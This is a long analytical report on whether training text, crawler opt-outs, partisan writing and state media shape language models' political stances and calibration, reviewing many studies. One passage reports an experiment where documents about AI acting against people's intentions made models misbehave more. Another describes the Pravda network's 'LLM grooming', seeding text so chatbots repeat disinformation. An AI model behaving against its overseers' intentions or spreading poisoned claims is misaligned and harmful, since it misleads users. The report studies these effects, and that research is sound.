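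The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. Mistral may already have learned enough from its much larger corpus, or that corpus may have included similar Norwegian text. Its developer has not published the training data, so de la Rosa and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Training the models to follow instructions also narrowed the gap, which suggests that post-training can make up for some missing text.

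After seeing the results, some rights-holders objected to the release of models trained on certain newspapers, including some in the base corpus. The researchers removed about 1 billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well as the originals. Losing a few newspapers did little harm, as in Fan and colleagues' experiments, while adding a national archive helped a lot.

I think the Norwegian and English results differ mostly because English has more text that can replace what was removed. English has trillions of tokens online, including many copies of popular articles. Norwegian has far less, and few websites republish a local newspaper from 1985. If so, restricting access to text could do more damage to models built for smaller languages, even though Apertus lost a smaller share of its text outside English.

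De la Rosa and colleagues also scored the models on social bias and on resisting common misconceptions, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring values. They report the results inconsistently for the models that started from Mistral. The model trained with copyrighted material is best in this category according to the text, but the model trained without it ranks first in the table. The tests cover stereotypes and false beliefs, so they would not show whether a model favors or opposes a policy.

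### What a test of values and stance would need

None of these three projects reports comparing political stance, default values or spread of opinion in models trained with and without opted-out text. Exam scores don't show whether these changed, since a model can score the same on a science exam and still answer differently when asked whether a city should cap rents, or score lower and keep the same opinions.

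To test this, researchers would need pairs of models like those of Fan and colleagues, with the same design and number of training tokens. They would need several pairs because two models trained on the same text may differ by chance, and asking one model more questions can't show how large those differences are. They should also train models with a random 8% of sites removed. If those models change as much as the ones trained without opted-out text, the refusals are not the cause. The starting corpus should include more news and argument than FineWeb-Edu does.

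The tests would have to separate three outcomes. For stance, researchers could ask models about many policies in several wordings. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) offers one method, which has models predict votes in parliament and compares the answers with how parties voted. For default values, open tasks such as drafting a housing plan would work better. For distributional calibration, researchers would sample many model answers to each question in an existing opinion survey. They should run each test on the base models and again after identical post-training, to see whether any difference lasts.

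The computing time required is a serious obstacle. De la Rosa and colleagues used about 50,000 GPU-hours for each 7-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch. Training three such models with opted-out text and three without would take about 300,000 GPU-hours, more than their whole project of 17 models took, and the random-removal models would add about 150,000.

Researchers could first run a cheaper test on the small models that Fan and colleagues already have. These models are too weak to discuss housing policy, but researchers could compare the probabilities each model assigns to "the city should cap rents" and "the city should not cap rents" in many contexts. A large difference between the models would justify the more expensive experiment. A small difference would be largely inconclusive, since the models were trained on educational text and may be too small to favor one position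 consistently.

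## Do models take the political positions of their training text?

Models usually share the broad political lean of the text they learned from, and experiments show that changing the text can move a model's positions. But the studies that compare models with their training text can't show that the text caused the lean, and a developer can use about a thousand prompts to shift a model's positions after pretraining. Nearly all of this evidence concerns positions on policies rather than default values, such as whether a housing plan puts current tenants or new homes first.

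### How much political text the corpora contain

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines random samples from four pretraining corpora, along with the post-training data for the model Olmo 3. Olmo 3 was trained on two of the corpora, first Dolma 3, its main corpus, and then Dolmino 3, a selected set of text. The other two are RefinedWeb, used for the model Falcon 2, and the Pile, a 2020 corpus used for the model Pythia. The researchers excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, which left about a million pretraining documents.

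Two open language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning, the document got that label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it got the more accurate model's label.

| Text | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
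| Dolmino 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were politically engaged, compared with 2.5% of the post-training ones.

The true imbalance may be larger, because the two models together missed left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. On 2,923 news articles that people had already rated, they found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from an Olmo corpus, they found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones.

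Neutral documents mislabelled as political are a bigger problem for the 5.4% figure. The models also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Their error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because they labelled only about one document in twenty as political. But the great majority of documents are neutral, so mislabelling even 1% of them would produce nearly a fifth of the political total. The instructions also relied on American vocabulary, and listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term although it is the tax's legal name.

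Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance by counting documents from 94 US news outlets, and 80–86% of the documents came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little evidence of an imbalance, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning. The count also covered only documents that the models had already labelled left or right.

The fine-tuning examples have by far the highest ratio. Their political text often discusses stereotypes, inclusion and respect for different groups, so some of the "left-leaning" documents may be chatbot answers that soften or decline an offensive request. People disagree about whether such answers are political.

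### How closely models match the text

To find the models' own positions, the researchers used 239 policy statements from voting advice tools in seven European countries. One proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote six versions of each statement, including a negation and an opposite to partly offset any tendency to agree with everything. They combined each version with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

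They averaged the answers into scores for eight policy issues, from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support. The issues were a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society (minority rights and gender equality), an open foreign policy, free-market economics, spending restraint, law and order, and limits on migration.

Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether documents supported or opposed each position. Its precision averaged 78% on 200 hand-labelled documents and fell to 69% on law and order. The score for a corpus is

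(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, so its score on that issue is 348/968, or 0.36.

The researchers correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training text. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The average over seven pairs of model and text was 0.88. Olmo 3 correlated at 0.92 with Dolma 3 before any post-training, and at 0.96 with the fine-tuning examples after fine-tuning. Falcon 2 correlated at 0.88 with RefinedWeb. Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, correlated at only 0.66 with the Pile, and this was not statistically significant.

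The most informative result is that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned left, as the later versions did, so the lean began before post-training. However, base models follow instructions poorly, and their positions were weaker and less consistent.

### Why the high correlation settles little

Each correlation rests on eight points, so it is imprecise. For Falcon 2, the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

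The corpora are also too similar to tell apart. Their scores correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and those of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. So Falcon 2's correlation with the Pile, which it did not train on, must mathematically lie between about 0.84 and 0.91. A model trained on any one of these corpora would match almost all of them.

The choice of issues raises the correlations further. Support counts as left-wing on four of the issues and right-wing on the other four, so any left-leaning model or corpus will tend to score above zero on the first four and below zero on the rest. If a model gave the left-wing answer to every question with equal force, regardless of its training text, its scores would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, based on the paper's document counts. Both figures are higher than the correlations for the real models trained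 on these corpora.

So the 0.88 mostly reflects that both the text and the models lean left. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek with a political questionnaire, and all eight came out economically left-wing and socially libertarian. Any of them would probably match a left-leaning corpus to some extent.

Ceron and colleagues found that most models had only a weak stance on law and order, an issue on which most of the text is also nearly balanced. This match suggests a closer link between the text and the models' positions, but RefinedWeb and the Pile are even closer to balance on migration by the published counts, which makes the match less distinctive. The researchers call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

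### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

An earlier comparison by Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, covered more issues, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had said whether they agreed with the ruling. The researchers asked eight models the same questions and collected 30 answers per case.

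They then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, and used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with those of human annotators, so individual scores are noisy.

Two versions of the first Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These figures are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues but are based on four times as many points. The study also gives some evidence that a shared left-wing lean isn't the whole explanation. If it were, the models should have resembled Democrats in the survey, and most didn't. The Olmo models and GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other corpora significantly better than they matched the opinions of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole.

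The comparison still doesn't link each model to its own training text. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data is secret, and several that were not trained on that exact corpus. Three of the corpora had very similar leanings. Llama 3 also rated the documents and was one of the models tested. If its leanings affected its ratings, models with similar leanings would seem closer to the text than they are.

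Xu and colleagues compared correlations using the Williams test, which would improve other studies too. One correlation may be larger than another by chance, and the test checks for this while accounting for the fact that two correlations involving the same model are not independent. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a version of its pretraining corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference was not significant.

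### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could reverse the scores on the four right-wing issues in Ceron and colleagues' existing data, so that a higher score always means further left. A general lean would then no longer produce a correlation, so the result would show whether a model leans left most strongly on the same issues as its text. They could also compare the 239 statements one by one instead of in eight averages, which would make the estimate much more precise.

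Another test is whether each model's positions match its own training corpus better than the other models' corpora. Free-market economics and an open foreign policy are good issues for this test because the Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from Olmo 3's corpora on both. If Pythia and Falcon 2 differed from Olmo 3 in the same way, a lean shared by all the models would not explain the difference.

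Showing that training text causes a model's political positions requires an experiment. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes how to alter chosen pretraining documents and retrain a model on the result. Researchers can choose how much text to change and which part of training to repeat, so they don't always have to start from scratch. For example, they could rewrite every document that favours rent caps so that it opposes them. If models learn positions issue by issue, the retrained model should become less favourable to rent caps but keep its views on migration. If a model instead has a general political outlook, its answers on both issues might move together. If post-training determines the model's positions, neither answer should change much in the finished assistant.

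### Whether closures have shifted the balance

Right-leaning outlets rarely refuse AI crawlers, so selective blocking should make newer corpora less left-leaning. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents fits this prediction, falling from 2.55 in the Pile to 2.27 in RefinedWeb, which dates from 2023, and 1.77 in Dolma 3, whose crawls run to the end of 2024. Ceron and colleagues also found a ratio of about 2.75 in a sample of Olmo 2's corpus, whose web text mostly predates 2023.

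Blocking is unlikely to explain most of this fall. Start with the Pile's ratio and suppose that every outlet refusing GPTBot lost all its text, old copies included. At the refusal rates for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, the ratio would become

2.55 × (1 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.041) = 2.14

That is about halfway to 1.77, and it exaggerates the effect because Dolma 3 includes text collected long before sites closed to crawlers. The ratio barely changes when calculated with the refusal rates for websites shared mainly by Democrats or mainly by Republicans, which are nearly equal.

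The developers also chose their text differently. The Pile combines hand-picked sources, including books and academic papers. Olmo 3's developers favoured science and software and repeated the pages their quality filter scored highest. A filter that scored explanatory pages higher than opinion pieces could change the ratio by itself.

FineWeb is a better guide than a comparison of the Pile with Dolma 3 because its makers process every crawl in the same way. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures, FineWeb's ratio of left-wing to right-wing hyperpartisan text fell by about 8% between 2020 and 2025, while the ratio fell by 31% from the Pile to Dolma 3. Even the 8% fall includes the effects of changes to the web other than platform restrictions.

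In one comparison, the share of documents from the 94 US news outlets fell from about 1.6% in RefinedWeb to 1.3% in Dolma 3. Closures, the filters, or both may have contributed.

### Continued training on partisan text

The first well-known experiment on the subject changed the training text directly. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on one of six collections of similar size. Three collections contained news from left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning outlets. The other three contained Reddit posts from left-wing, right-wing or non-political subreddits, drawn from the Pushshift archive. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text.

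They measured the results with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and another program classified the reply as agreement or disagreement.

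The models generally moved left or right in line with the political leaning of their training text. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. The Reddit average must include shifts in opposite directions that partly cancel out, because the six-point shift would otherwise make it higher.

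Feng and colleagues also split the collections into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text usually ended up further from the centre. This suggests that the date of the text matters as well as who wrote it. A corpus with only old Reddit posts could therefore give a model the political arguments of an earlier period. Training on more partisan text and making more passes through it did not keep moving the models further from the centre, and their economic scores stayed near it.

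The team then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. Overall accuracy hardly differed between them, but their errors affected different groups. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 on hate speech against LGBTQ+ people and 86.2 on hate speech against white people, while the one trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.4 and 86.9. An average test score can therefore miss a change in how a model treats particular groups, which is a reason for caution about the small gaps that Fan and colleagues found on standard tests after removing opted-out text.

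RoBERTa and GPT-2 are very small by today's standards, and neither was a chatbot. The added text was all of one political type and came last in training, whereas platform restrictions change the shares of different sources in a very large training mixture by a few percentage points.

### Newer experiments

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in November on two modern models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They measured how readily a model accepts a user's argument over a five-turn debate. Other models played the users, each with an assigned political outlook, and argued for or against the statements of the Political Compass.

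The researchers had users of every outlook argue both sides, to separate the effect of a user's outlook from that of the position they defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. Across four models, the chance of accepting the argument was 13.6 percentage points higher for left-wing users than for right-wing ones, after the researchers adjusted for the position and other differences.

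They then fine-tuned the Qwen models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Grok. Both sets covered the same 52,304 subjects, so the main difference was how the articles presented them.

| Model | Advantage of left-wing users after Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 points | +0.1 points |

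This is strong evidence that the way text presents politics can affect a model's behaviour, because the comparison holds the subjects and the type of training constant. It is weaker evidence about closures. The researchers trained the models on the articles last, and the articles would make up only about 0.0005% of the documents in Olmo 3's web pool. They might have had no visible effect if the researchers had spread them through pretraining.

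Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining text itself and then measured something closer to default values. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra machine-written documents about AI acting against people's intentions made the models misbehave more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

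Of the experiments described here, this one most directly supports the idea that pretraining text can shape a finished assistant's priorities, but it is uncertain how far the result extends to politics. A model may apply a document about a helpful AI to itself because the document describes the role it will later play, whereas a newspaper column on rent caps gives no hint about how an AI should behave. The researchers also added documents on a single theme, while a closure removes text on every subject a site covers.

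### Pretraining against post-training

The main argument that models get their political positions from pretraining is that it comes first and supplies far more text. Dolma 3 takes up about 4 terabytes, while the fine-tuning examples take up 3 gigabytes. Olmo 3's positions already leaned left before fine-tuning, and the match between text and model rose only slightly afterwards. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the Olmo models' opinions and their post-training data. That test was weak, though, because only 15 of the 32 court cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data and only 10 had any in the preference data.

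Post-training text can influence a model more than its small amount suggests, because it directly teaches the model how to answer users. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and tested them at many points with open-ended questions about values. Fine-tuning on example answers quickly brought the models' stances into line with those examples. The usual next step, training on preferences between answers, changed those stances little. If the same holds for Olmo 3, its fine-tuning data, with a ratio of 6.28, is a likely source of the assistant's political lean. But *Value Drifts* studied only post-training, so it can't show how much of a stance was present before then.

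The people involved in post-training may also have their own views. Löhr and colleagues point out that the workers who rate chatbot answers come from a limited range of backgrounds and that these workers' preferences pass into the model, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The political training by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, shows how much a developer can change with about 1,000 prompts. It made the model more even-handed and also changed how much weight the model gave to different people's lives, which the training had not covered. The researchers calculated these weights from the model's choices between outcomes that affected different groups. Before the training, the model gave the lives of every non-white racial group much less weight than those of white people. Afterwards, the weights were much closer to equal across racial groups, and the same happened for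 religions, political orientations and public figures.

Post-training can produce this kind of balance without erasing what the model learned earlier. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers steered a model's internal activity in directions associated with partisan content, such as progressive advocacy. The base model's text shifted in the same direction, but the post-trained version wrote balanced text whichever way they steered it, even though it still contained the partisan directions. If other models work the same way, a shift in the pretraining corpus could change how a model represents politics internally without changing its ordinary answers.

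The evidence suggests that developers' post-training choices affect a model's political positions more than changes in the corpus do, at least for large companies' assistants. The differences between versions of Grok also support this view. Platform restrictions seem to change the political mix of a corpus by a few percentage points, and nobody has shown that a change of this size survives careful post-training. However, no experiment has compared the two influences directly, which would require training a model for each combination of several corpora and several kinds of post-training.

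Any effect of closures is most likely to last where there is little post-training. Universities and small companies often use base models, or assistants with light post-training, and they also depend most on open corpora. Post-training data also includes little about specific issues. If over half of a list of prominent Supreme Court cases had no relevant fine-tuning documents, a city's rent rules probably have none. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that a model can apply a general habit of balance to such a question, but the arguments it can give for each side, and how well it states them, still depend largely on whose writing it was trained on.

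## State media: what freely available political text does to a model

Some governments publish political writing free of charge and want it copied as widely as possible, so it stays available to AI developers when other publishers restrict access to theirs. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces text written or selected by the Chinese state from an open training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper's experiment shows that extra training on such text makes a model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but not that restrictions by other publishers have had this effect.

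### State wording in an open corpus

China's central government sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can trace the same wording across many newspapers. Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both sets "state-coordinated" media.

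They then searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. A program listed every run of five words in each document and scored the overlap with each state-coordinated article on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% contained copied text, and the other judged that 95% did. Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article.

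About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was much higher for political subjects, reaching 24% for documents about plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the average rate.

The paper reports that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but that figure compares documents containing copied wording with pages on Wikipedia's own site. For a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way and found a ratio of 12.

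Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Many others were on commercial sites, including those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who excluded every state outlet would therefore still collect most of the state's wording. For the same reason, counting by outlet gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2.

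### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised state phrases. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

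The models are unlikely to have completed the official slogans by guessing. The researchers checked how each opening continued in a sample of 9.5 million documents, and found that the state phrases had more varied endings than the ordinary ones. But ordinary websites repeat these slogans too, so completing one doesn't prove that a model trained on a state newspaper. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that they had seen the articles themselves.

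The team repeated the test in 2026 on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, the web page about the rerun, reports that newer and larger models memorise more. Part of the increase may come from changes in the method, which gave the newer models clearer instructions and let them write longer answers.

### Further training on state text

To test for an effect on answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

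- newspaper articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length, excluding any that overlapped with state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples and saved a version after every 6,400. They then gave every version the same short post-training, mostly in English, and asked it in Chinese 144 questions about China. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favourable to China.

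After just 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also moved answers in this direction, but less. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripts add to it. The paper illustrates the difference with one question:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? |
|---|---|
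| None | Yes |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The models' answers did not differ as clearly on every question. Even the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes when asked whether Chinese local elections were fair.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, weaker in English, and spread to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Answers about other countries changed much less. The researchers found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. When they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, the effect shrank, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training can weaken what a model learned from its corpus.

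The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, but not how much more favourable they became. Its published margin of error covers only differences between questions, not how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training. Still, the matched articles make the study a stronger test of cause than the correlations Ceron and colleagues found between models and their corpora. The study measures a stance towards one government, which is narrower than a model's default values.

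### How large the dose was

The 6,400 examples held at most 512 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total, which is less than 0.0002% of the 2 trillion tokens on which Meta had trained Llama 2. Real corpora hold far more state text. CulturaX contains about 75 times as many matches as the 41,517 scripted articles in the experiment.

But CulturaX has about 60 other documents for every match, while the model in the experiment was trained only on scripted articles at the end of its pretraining. Models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this probably increased the effect. They describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

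An easy follow-up would be to mix scripted articles into the ordinary web pages at 1.64%, or about 1,050 of the 64,000 examples. If the model's answers were still more favourable than after training on ordinary pages alone, the result would apply much better to real corpora.

Closures would only slightly raise the state-coordinated share of the whole corpus. Opt-outs removed 8% of Apertus's English data. If other sites withdrew the same share of all the Chinese text and the state withdrew nothing, state-coordinated documents would rise from 1.64% of the corpus to 1.78% (1.64/0.92). The experiment can't show whether a model would respond to so small a change. The change could be larger on a narrow subject: if half of the other documents about party plenums disappeared, the state-coordinated share would rise from 24% to 39%.

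### Different answers in different languages

If state text affects commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that readers could not tell which language each came from. Nine research assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

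AI judges picked the Chinese-prompted answer in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern held for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real people had asked a chatbot or posted on Chinese question sites.

The researchers then looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models generally were to its government in the national language relative to English. In the team's 2026 rerun with newer models, the correlation between favourability and press freedom was −0.89.

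The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which suggests that it wasn't simply a result of models being more positive in some languages than in others. The original pattern mostly remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison.

Governments that publish propaganda also censor their critics, so a model's answers in Chinese might favour Beijing because its training data included state articles or because it included few critical ones. Comparing languages can't separate the two explanations. Waight and colleagues treat both as forms of state control over the media. They accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the combined results.

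This distinction matters for closures because if missing criticism is enough to change a model's answers, newspapers that block crawlers could have a similar effect without any new propaganda, though nobody has tested this.

Results for the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that differences between languages can have causes other than training text. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that its R1 model gave about 1.5 times as many propaganda-like answers as OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Chinese, but about the same number in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test about Taiwan's sovereignty, found more bias from DeepSeek in English than in Chinese. The paper notes that this is the opposite of what training text alone would predict, and offers deliberate tuning for foreign readers as a speculative explanation.

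### Public broadcasters leave and state outlets stay

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that closures have changed the mix of state-funded news. They took state media pages from FineWeb and used ratings from State Media Monitor, a research project, to separate government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013, about 67% in early 2023 and 93% by mid-2025.

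The researchers applied the project's 2025 ratings to every year, so the rise reflects changes in the number of pages, not changes in the ratings. The choice of ratings affects the percentages. In 2025, for example, the project reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

The researchers attribute the jump since 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling, because pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. The timing fits the spread of bans on Common Crawl's crawler among reputable news sites, which misinformation sites rarely adopted. But the researchers inferred the cause from page counts, and Common Crawl may also have changed which pages it visited.

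The rise to 93% also doesn't mean that corpora are filling up with propaganda. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above gives each group's part of the whole corpus:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent public broadcasters | 0.22% | 0.01% |

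The share from controlled outlets barely rose, and it is less than half its early 2017 level. The larger change was that public broadcasters almost disappeared from the count. The count excludes private newspapers, so it can't show how much other reporting remains on the same subjects.

One side of a dispute can supply far more state media text than the other. In a sample of articles from state-controlled outlets, Li and colleagues found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. On most topics concerning Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements. State media also make up a much larger share of the web in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. If a few sites in such a language blocked crawlers, the mix could change much more than it would in English.

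### The Pravda network and live search

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in 2024. The sites are awkward to use and attract few readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested that the articles might be intended for AI crawlers instead, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The non-profit estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

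NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's pages. The links are good evidence that the chatbots found the pages through live search, but not that developers had trained models on them.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the scale of the problem that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of the 416 answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search returns whatever exists.

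The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard's test included leading questions and requests from users who wanted to spread the claim. Such prompts show how a chatbot can fail, but neutral questions better indicate what most people will see.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that search results can change a model's answers without further training. They gave four models state media articles and questions about 251 disputed territories. A country's articles moved answers towards its claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but not more accurate when judged against Wikipedia. The models were from 2024, so newer ones may handle such sources better.

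If a newspaper blocks the programs that fetch pages for chatbots, it may create a data void, where a search finds only the state's account of an event. A newspaper that blocks only training crawlers avoids this.

The case for an effect through training is much weaker. Even if Common Crawl had collected a full year of the network's articles and no filter had removed any, they would make up about 0.04% of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents. Many of the articles are copies of each other, and developers usually delete duplicates, though translations would remain. Researchers could look for an effect by turning off search and testing whether models complete the network's distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese scripts.

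## Calibration on contested questions

Training on partisan text or state media can change which side a model takes. A different corpus might also affect how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy (factual calibration), or how well the spread of its answers matches the spread of opinion among people (distributional calibration). A theorem and some small experiments suggest that platform restrictions could make models invent more facts. On matters of opinion, post-training can narrow a model's answers so much that a modest change in the corpus would have little visible effect.

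### Confidence and accuracy

The usual measure of factual calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 claims about past rent caps. It is 90% confident in 50 of them, and 40 of those (80%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 50, and 33 of those (66%) are right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.08. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

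A well-calibrated model can still know very little. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts the yearly average chance of rain every day. Measuring calibration also requires known answers. Researchers can check a model's answer about when a city capped its rents, but they can't mark it right or wrong on whether caps reduce building in the long run while economists still disagree. On a contested question, researchers can therefore measure calibration only on the settled facts that each side draws on.

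Post-training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

### Why a calibrated base model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. In their simplified setting, each training document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts are true. They also adapt calibration to a model that writes freely, requiring that statements the model produces with a given probability be, on average, equally common in real text.

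Some facts in future text will be new, however large the training text is. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical method, predicts the share of future fact mentions that will be new by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text by the total number of fact mentions there. If many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. But nothing in its training text shows which unseen statements are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to inventions. For at least 99% of possible training sets,

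invention rate ≥ once-only share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny for a large corpus.

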